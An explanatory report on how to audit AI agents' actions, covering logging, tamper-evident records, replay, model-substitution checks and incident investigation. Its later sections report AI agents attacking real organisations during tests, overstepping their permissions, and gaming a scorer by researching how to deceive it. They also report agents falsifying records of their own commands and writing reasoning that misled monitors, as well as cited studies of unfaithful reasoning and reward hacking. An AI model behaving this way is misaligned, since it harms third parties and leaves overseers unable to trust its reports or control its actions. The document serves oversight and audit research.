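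| Permission check | The rule the software applied, and its verdict | Whether the request passed the check or the check never ran |
| Approval | Which manager approved what, and when | Whether a manager approved this refund or the agent reused an old code |
| Result | The payment service's reply | Whether the money moved, and whether a retry after a timeout moved it twice |

Other sources can fill some gaps. The bank statement shows the result, and a manager's email might confirm an approval. But if the supplier overwrites the system prompt with every update, nobody outside the company can recover the old one.

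The trace also has to include failed attempts. If it contains only the payment that went through, an auditor won't learn that the payment software rejected the agent's first request and that the agent then tried a different manager's code.

In long disputes, the log needs a further entry because agent software often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, and the model then works from the summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording each of these replacements, along with any rollback of the agent to an earlier state. Without these records, an auditor who has only the customer's original messages may blame the model for ignoring something it never received.

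Records can also mislead. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When OpenClaw hands work to a second agent, the second agent's transcript can label the instructions as a user's, although the first agent wrote them. Investigators can correct this by matching the transcript with other files. Comparing files can also expose tampering, for example if a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript. However, OpenClaw may soon delete some of the entries that link the two agents. Depending on the settings, it removes them as soon as the work is finished or, by default, 60 minutes after creating them, so an investigator working a month later would not find them.

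*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning text. It suggests that the companies that deploy an agent should set up the logging to suit how the agent is used and protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, it suggests that whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. Under this division, the shop that deploys the refund agent can't leave all the logging to the supplier.

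### Rules that nobody can check

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a system's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The records must contain every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it (action recoverability). They must cover each phase of the work, including retries, approvals and handovers (lifecycle coverage), and contain the information needed to tell whether the system followed a given rule (policy checkability). They must connect each action to all parties responsible for it, from the program that carried it out to the person who started the task (responsibility attribution). And the auditor must be able to trust that nobody has secretly changed the records (evidence integrity).

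A system can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth. Even within a single condition, a log can seem more complete than it is. For example, if a log has an entry for each of 1,000 payments but leaves out the amounts, an auditor cannot reconstruct any of the payments.

The paper's most useful idea is that an auditor checking a rule against the records can reach a third verdict besides compliance and violation, which is that the question is undecidable from the record. Suppose a test of 200 over-limit requests finds no violations, but the agent made four payments for which the approval entry is missing. Counting those four as passes would treat missing data as evidence of safety, when all four might have been unapproved and the failure rate in the test could be as high as 2%, or 20 times the supplier's limit.

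Nian and colleagues also prove a short proposition about missing fields. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and take every step of the agent's work that could supply one of them. By their definition, an auditor can decide the rule only if

*F* ⊆ (fields recovered from step 1) ∪ (fields recovered from step 2) ∪ …

If one required field is missing from the record of every step, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. For example, if the log's format has no place for the approver's name, nobody can use the log to check whether a manager approved any of the shop's large refunds, no matter how many refunds it records.

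The proposition depends on listing the required fields correctly. Suppose the rule is that a manager must approve any refund above $100. The amount alone shows that a $60 refund complied, even if the approver's name is missing. The proposition also covers only rules that a computer can check, such as this one. No list of fields would settle whether the agent treated a customer fairly.

### Four grades of tamper protection

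An auditor with a complete record still has to check whether anyone edited it. Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection against editing from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What it does for the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change $900 to $90 without leaving a sign |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no code ties each entry to its original wording |
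| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks its link to the entries after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check who signed the entries and whether they have changed since, without relying on the original system |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing even one character gives a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry.

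Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry in a simple hash chain undetected by recomputing every later hash. The shop can detect this with little effort by having the supplier send it the latest hash every evening. If anyone then rewrites an earlier entry, the recomputed chain will no longer match the hashes the shop has kept.

A signature shows that whoever holds the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the text was true, because a supplier with the key can sign a false entry. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing an old log doesn't reveal changes made before the signing. Even the highest level can't reveal an action that never entered the log, because the chain is intact without it. The shop has to compare the log with its bank statement to find missing payments.

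### How auditable agents are now

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three kinds of evidence, all from tools they developed themselves.

They first report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These findings concern security rather than record-keeping, but a tool's log is less trustworthy if an attacker can easily manipulate the tool. The total may be inflated. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false alarms. In the six projects, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

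The second kind of evidence is stronger. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a supplier can't reasonably refuse to keep such records on grounds of speed. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test, but by the rule for zero failures, it could still miss about 1 attack in 16. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The records usually identify the program that made the call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

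The third kind concerns missing logs. The researchers had several agents write a text together and hid statistical signals in each agent's wording. With the right key, an auditor could then attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent from the text alone. In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, the figure fell to 22% to 24%. Guessing among four to six agents would get about that share right, but the other methods scored between 0% and 4%, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure than the share of correct answers. The method works only if someone added the signals beforehand, and it can't recover a missing approval.

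Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out a complete audit of a working system. They also looked only at open-source projects, and commercial systems may keep better records than the ones outsiders can see.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that even an incomplete record can narrow down what an agent did. If trustworthy records show that the refund agent never had access to the customer database, an auditor can rule out a leak through the agent without knowing what else it did. Tallam's test program reconstructed the evidence correctly in every trial, but it contained only the core of the system and didn't involve a live agent.

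### A score for reconstructability

Nian and colleagues' conditions apply to a whole system. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scores the records behind one particular claim. The method divides what an auditor might need to recover into eight properties:

- the agent's actions
- the permissions it had
- what any monitor saw
- the policy in force
- who was responsible
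- whether a replay is possible
- whether the evidence is enough to decide the claim
- whether there are signs that the agent knew it was in a test

Each property has a fixed list of required elements, and its score is

*r* = elements present / elements required

A claim's score is the lowest *r* among the properties it depends on. Suppose the supplier claims that the $900 refund followed the shop's approval policy. That claim depends on three of the properties.

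| Property | Required elements | Present in the refund's trace | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool used, arguments, result, change it caused | All four | 4/4 |
| Permission | Action requested, verdict, rule applied, person whose authority the agent used | Action requested and verdict | 2/4 |
| Policy state | Policy version, settings in force, link between these and the time of the decision | Policy version | 1/3 |

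The claim scores 1/3. The mean of the three properties is higher, at 0.61, only because the supplier recorded the payment itself thoroughly. The auditor still can't tell whose authority the agent used or which settings applied at the time.

The score is best used to find the gaps that most need filling, and Solozobov also presents it as a diagnosis rather than a certificate. A score of 1/3 isn't the probability that the refund was proper. Even a higher score may not be good enough, because a single missing element can make a rule undecidable. If a trace scores 3/4 on permission but lacks the manager's name, nobody can confirm from it that a manager approved the refund.

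Solozobov then applied a released version of the tool to four existing traces. A coding session and a web-research task, both from public collections, each scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, scored 0.667, and a synthetic trace built for the purpose scored 0.833. The two public traces had different gaps. The coding trace didn't identify anything that had judged or monitored the agent, while the research trace had an incomplete record of raw messages and tool calls.

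These figures come from the released tool, which averages twelve simpler checks, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, instead of applying the minimum rule. Two of the checks give credit for information that isn't in the trace. The minimum rule remains untested on real traces. One author chose the required elements, and no second person has checked the choices. The public traces were never meant to support a safety claim. The results show that records of apparently successful runs can differ a great deal, but four traces are too few to establish how common the gaps are.

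None of the four traces met the conditions for a replay, and Solozobov didn't run one. For example, none of the three real traces identified the exact model version.

Solozobov also warns that a monitor's name in a log isn't evidence that the monitor checked the step in question. The same monitor's name appears in two invented payment logs, but in one of them the monitor had scored only one of three risky steps and missed a transfer and a deletion.

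### Two kinds of replay

An auditor can replay the $900 refund without running the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, the system supplies these saved responses to the rest of the software, which should then behave exactly as it did before. A strict mode catches hidden dependencies, such as a program's use of the current time. If the payment software skipped its check during a nightly update, a strict replay might reveal that the outcome depended on the clock.

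This kind of replay tests everything around the model. It can't show whether the model would request the same refund again, because the model's part is a recording. To find that out, the auditor has to send the original request to the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment, since the company hosting the model may have changed it. The answer may differ even if the model hasn't changed.

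### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

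Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

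Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two answers differ in one token, the model is continuing different texts, so the rest of the answers can differ even more.

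The same request can also get different answers when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this by sending requests one at a time, so batching was not the cause. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this numerical noise has little effect when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but a large effect between 0.2 and 0.8. Rerunning an obvious refund request will therefore probably give the same decision. Borderline requests are more likely to get a different decision, and people are also most likely to dispute these.

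One failed attempt to reproduce the $900 refund therefore wouldn't show that the record is false. If the model issues the refund in 5% of runs on the same request, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 reruns will produce it. Repeated runs are still useful because they give a rough estimate of how often the model makes that decision.

### What repeatable answers cost

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an operator who wants exact repeats has to fix the seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, so that the random choices repeat. The operator also has to make the chips add numbers in the same order however busy the server is.

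With its own version of this second fix, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version by the developers of the serving software SGLang. The overhead varies a lot with the model and the workload. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual fix can cut a server's output by up to 74%.

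Zhao and colleagues get the same repeatability more efficiently by padding every batch to one fixed size while the model generates text, so that the order of the sums never changes. Their system produced 15% to 324% more output than the usual fix. The method works best on busy servers, because most of each batch is padding when there are few requests.

A supplier may not need to make every answer repeatable. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that required a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch by 56%. The paper proposes generating text at normal speed and then checking only the answers that have to be repeatable. The refund supplier could do this only for requests above $100.

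Even then, CoRun guarantees the same answer only if the model weights, chips, software, number format and division of work between chips are all the same. An auditor who reruns the refund on a university's computers may therefore get a different answer even if nobody has done anything wrong. To repeat the run exactly, the auditor needs the supplier's set-up or a faithful copy of it.

### Which model answered?

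The model version in the refund's trace is only a name that some software recorded. A company that hosts models can save money by running a smaller or more compressed model under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those of the official versions. Mistakes can have a similar effect. Anthropic has disclosed that a fault in its service made its models write worse answers and went unnoticed for weeks.

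Customers can send test questions to a service and compare the answers with those of the real model, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider has swapped the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on services that were running the model they claimed, Qwen3.5-27B. Every method wrongly reported a substitution in at least one permitted configuration, and three rejected every service that had switched off the model's reasoning mode. Permitted changes like this sometimes altered the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a cheap derivative did, so allowing a wider margin of error would let real substitutions through.

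Lu and colleagues propose listing the permitted configurations in the claim itself. An auditor then rejects the claim only if no single configuration on the list can explain all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4% with the same kinds of evidence. This result is another reason for a safety claim to name the whole configured system, including which settings the supplier may change.

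A service could pass an overall check and still have used the wrong model for the $900 refund decision. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider may use a substitute model on only a small share of requests, which saves some money and is hard to detect.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the output. The provider and the auditor agree on the sampling seed in advance. The auditor later runs the recorded request and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each step. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, despite numerical noise. From 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly whether the model had been compressed to 4 bits per number.

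This requires a copy of the model, so for a closed model only the developer or an assessor with white-box access could do it. A refund decision may also be much shorter than 300 tokens, in which case the auditor would have to combine several decisions and could draw a conclusion only about the group.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which revealed the same compression after only two tokens. A fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with the activity, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could produce an answer some other way, run it through the right model and get a valid fingerprint. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would give much stronger protection but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token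 answer, plus about 23 days of preparation.

### A test that anyone can commission

A buyer can hire an outsider to try to reconstruct real decisions from the supplier's logs, rather than accept the supplier's description of them.

1. **Draw decisions at random.** Use a list that the supplier doesn't control, such as the shop's bank statement, so that payments missing from the log can be among them. Take some refused requests from the shop's customer emails too.
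2. **Add some staged requests.** Have a few people pose as customers and write down exactly what they did, so that the right answer is known.
3. **Plant faults in copies of the records.** Delete an approval from one, change an amount in another and remove a failed attempt from a third. Leave most of the records alone, and keep the list of changes secret.
4. **Hand over only the records.** The outsider shouldn't be able to phone the supplier's engineers, because they may not be available or willing to help after a real accident.
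5. **Ask for a written account of each decision.** It should state what the customer asked for, what the agent did, which rule applied and who approved the payment. It should end with one of the three verdicts: complied, violated or undecidable.
6. **Rerun whatever the records allow.** Start with the saved model responses, then send the original request to the model several times.
7. **Compare the accounts with the truth.** Use the bank statement, the managers' own records, the staged customers' notes and the list of planted faults.

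The shop should count correct, undecidable and wrong accounts separately. Suppose the outsider reconstructs 48 of 60 decisions correctly, calls nine undecidable and gets three wrong. The three wrong accounts are the most worrying, because in a real dispute somebody would have acted on them. The nine undecidable ones may be easy to fix. For example, if they all lack the approver's name, the supplier can add that field to the log.

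If an outsider correctly reconstructs all 59 randomly chosen decisions, the shop can be 95% confident that this outsider would fail on at most 1 in 20 decisions of the same kind. Catching all 20 planted alterations supports a weaker limit on the failure rate, because an outsider who misses 1 in 7 would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The outsider's results on the untouched records also matter, because someone who calls every record suspicious will catch every planted alteration.

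*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles part of this test. An AI auditor had to find specific evidence in 44 records of financial agents at work. When the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when given the same files without that organisation, and 27.6% when given only the final files. The researchers couldn't replay any of the decisions in either case. The auditor only had to look up evidence, not judge whether anyone had broken a rule, so its task was easier than the shop's. Even so, a supplier that hands over a folder of unconnected files has not done enough.

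Good records also don't guarantee that a reader will notice a problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors looking for planted problems did little better than chance. Planting faults in the shop's test would give some idea of how far to trust the person reading the records.

A random sample will mostly contain ordinary refunds, so the shop should also include every payment above some amount and every one that led to a complaint.

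### Privacy, storage and security

The records in such a test contain customers' names, addresses and messages, and perhaps their bank details. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for recording and replaying agents, warns that recordings may also contain secrets. The tool removes sensitive values before it records anything. This is safer than cleaning up a log later, but a poorly designed filter could remove a field that an auditor needs.

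Usually the supplier can remove the sensitive value and keep what the auditor needs from it. It can replace each card number with a code that stays the same throughout the records, so an auditor can see that nine refunds went to one card without learning its number. It can also encrypt customers' messages and give the key only to an auditor investigating a particular dispute. Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction and encryption, but concede they haven't shown which of these methods would keep records good enough for an audit while satisfying privacy law.

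Storage is cheap for the shop. If each trace takes 200 kilobytes, a year's 20,000 over-limit requests would take up 4 gigabytes. At the same size, a company that handles a billion queries a day would produce 200 terabytes of records daily, so it has good reason to keep full traces only for risky actions and a random sample of the rest. It has to decide in advance which traces to keep, because it can't go back and record one that later turns out to matter.

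A detailed log is also useful to thieves because it may reveal managers' approval codes, fraud-detection rules and tricks that have worked on the agent before. The shop and the supplier should leave working passwords and codes out of the log, restrict who can read it, and record who does. The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete log entries.

These costs justify recording less about harmless actions, but not leaving the approver's name out of the record of a $900 refund. The shop should keep the traces of large refunds for at least as long as a customer or the bank can dispute them. If the shop also wants to replay a decision with the live model, the supplier has to keep the old model version running, and the supplier may plan to retire that version much sooner. In that case, the shop should run its reconstruction test before then.

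## Can the records show why a system acted as it did?

A complete trace of the $900 refund would show that the customer asked for $900, the agent requested that amount, the payment software skipped its check, and no manager approved the refund. The shop would then know that the agent broke the rule, but not why, and each possible cause needs a different repair. The agent may have misread the order, followed an instruction hidden in the receipt, mistaken the customer for a manager, or given too much weight to the shop's instruction to keep customers happy.

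A condition helped to cause the payment if changing it, and nothing else, changes how often the agent pays:

effect = P(payment | condition present) − P(payment | condition absent)

If the agent pays in 40 of 100 reruns with the sentence about happy customers and in 5 of 100 without it, the sentence raises the payment rate by 35 percentage points. An investigator who can't rerun the agent this way has to rely on less direct evidence.

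| Source | What the investigator does | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reads what the agent wrote before it asked for the payment | Which considerations the agent put into words at the time | The text may leave out what mattered |
| Later answers | Stops a copy of the run and asks the agent about it | Whether the model can recognise the problem when asked | Answers depend on the wording |
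| Internal activity | Uses software to interpret the computations inside the model | Whether the model may have registered something it didn't write | The software can produce false descriptions |
| Altered reruns | Changes one condition and runs the model again | Whether that condition affects how often the model acts this way | The rerun may differ from the original in other ways |

### What models leave out of their reasoning

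In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

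An investigator who finds no mention of the hidden instruction in the refund agent's reasoning therefore can't conclude that it had no effect.

Reasoning text can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a monitor, usually another model, could predict properties of a model's behaviour from that model's output. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

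These results are compatible because detecting an improper influence requires only an occasional mention of it. If a model mentions the influence in 25% of cases, and the cases are independent, a monitor that reads 20 of them has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention. At a 2% rate, the chance falls to 33%. Someone investigating a single $900 refund has only one case to read, so even at the 25% rate, what the model wrote is a poor basis for explaining the refund.

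Tests on newer models in 2026 show that reasoning text can also mislead a monitor. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

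Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Because the reasoning described a simulation, the monitor had treated the actions as harming nobody. In another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed an attack by an unreleased research model if the model hadn't written about the harm it had done. It therefore seems sensible to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning. Solozobov adds that identical monitor scores can mean different things if the monitors received different material, so the record should state what each one received.

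Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5's interpretation of its situation was reasonable. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only three pieces, about 1%, as coming from real systems. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the separate copies had to answer the question. But even when the original run took a position, it recognised a real system less than 2% of the time.

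### Answers given afterwards

When investigators question a model about a past run, the answer comes from a new run that takes text from the old one as input, not from memory like a human witness's. Anthropic, for example, cut each transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question, and had the model continue from there.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

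In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic later asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, and the model always conceded that it did not. The follow-up may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or it may have pushed the model towards the expected answer. In either case, an investigator could not tell from the answers what led to the attack.

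Anthropic questioned two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about these transcripts. Both admitted bias almost every time, although other models had written the transcripts. These admissions are judgements about a text. They may be correct and may be a good sign about the newer models, but they aren't first-hand accounts of what happened inside the model that acted.

### Looking inside the model

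Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description contained a sign that the environment was real, but the surrounding text did not. A different tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

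Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The descriptive tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same sign for a model that had no doubts. If that rate were also 19%, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the result would not be evidence of doubts.

For the research model, the tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would never attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison helps, but how much depends on the number of answers in the second group. If there were only 15, for example, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs even if they were equally common in both groups.

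### Changing one condition

Anthropic got the clearest result for Opus 4.7 by restarting the model at key moments in the incident, adding one piece of information, and counting how often it still accessed the real company's system.

| Information added | Reruns in which the model accessed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
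| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model had no permission changed its behavior a lot, while more evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. This fits the model's reasoning, in which it openly described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. The operator's message is weaker evidence about the cause than the notice, because a direct order might stop a model whatever it believed about its permission.

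With Mythos 5, the reruns cast doubt on the model's own account that it attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. Stronger signs of a real internet, introduced just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. If belief in a simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by the original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Certainty therefore affected the model's behavior, but what it wrote about its beliefs was a poor guide to what it would do.

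Reruns can also show that an outcome was partly luck. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which looks reassuring in the transcript. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued for much longer.

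All these reruns began partway through an incident, so the model's context already included its own misconduct, which can strongly affect what it does next. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it. The reruns are therefore better evidence of why the attacks continued than of why they began.

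### METR's Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.

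The investigators had two main sets of records. One held more than 70,000 messages and files from a shared storage area that the agents had turned into a message board. The other held about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

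The three investigators couldn't read all this in six days, so they had AI agents search and summarise it, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had deliberately lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

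METR had an analysis agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 had both labels. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records to be the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

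This still changed the explanation of the incident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's earlier account was that agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

The agents' conduct supports METR's conclusion independently of the labels. Within hours they had worked out the answers the test would accept, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, agents went on researching the scorer for days, and some ruined their own chances in order to get information for the others. Agents seeking only answers would have had little reason to do this.

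| Finding | What it rested on | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts | A small part of the activity is missing |
| Most wanted to learn about the scorer | An AI's interpretation of their reasoning, supported by their conduct | The motives overlap, and people checked few of the labels |
| Some falsified the record of their own commands | Clear signs in at least 96 transcripts | More skilful falsification might leave no sign |
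| They rarely reasoned about hiding from people | AI searches that found only weak examples | The searches could have missed stronger ones |
| None tried to alert a human | An AI search that found three to six agents considering it | The search could have missed an attempt |

Some of the numbers depend on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. At least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and about 50% were under looser ones.

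METR could not test its explanation by rerunning the agents with one condition changed, because about 95% of them had run on a research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Nobody could find out, for instance, whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that no scorer would read their transcripts. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had earlier proposed that investigations of serious incidents should cover this.

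Better access improved the findings during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen largely for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell from them what share of the agents on the board had joined it. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

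Readers can check much less than METR could. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, so it paraphrased others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that METR and Redwood's assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis, so where the two reports agree about the agents' behaviour, they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

### Anthropic's revised account and the Opus 4.6 case

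Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures. Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said. The transcripts hadn't changed, but Anthropic had compared the models' words with their behaviour in reruns, and its new explanation was biased reasoning and recklessness.

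The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic compared the text the model produced during the incident with its answers to later questions.

| Question | Reasoning at the time | Later answers |
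|---|---|---|
| Were the targets part of the exercise? | 87% of passages treated them that way | 79% said they were built for it; 21% said they were real systems included by arrangement |
| Could they belong to an unrelated third party? | 1% of passages raised this, all around one point | The model never chose this as the most likely explanation |
| Was the model authorised to attack them? | No passage questioned it | Always yes |

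The later answers fit the general direction of the reasoning but leave out the doubt. Someone who had only the answers would conclude that the possibility of an innocent victim had never come up, when it had appeared in the reasoning before the model carried on. This omission doesn't prove that the answers were dishonest, because the doubt was brief and reasoning can include a possibility without treating it as the most likely explanation.

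The model tried to abandon the task as soon as its target became unreachable, and seven more times later, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. This suggests that having no way to quit contributed to the attack. In a rerun of a different incident, the research model always quit within four turns of losing its target when it had a working way to do so. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, and a similar rerun would directly test this explanation.

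Anthropic might not have found the incident without an outsider's involvement. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has an agreement to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its reading of that incident, though they can't repeat the work on the model's internal activity.

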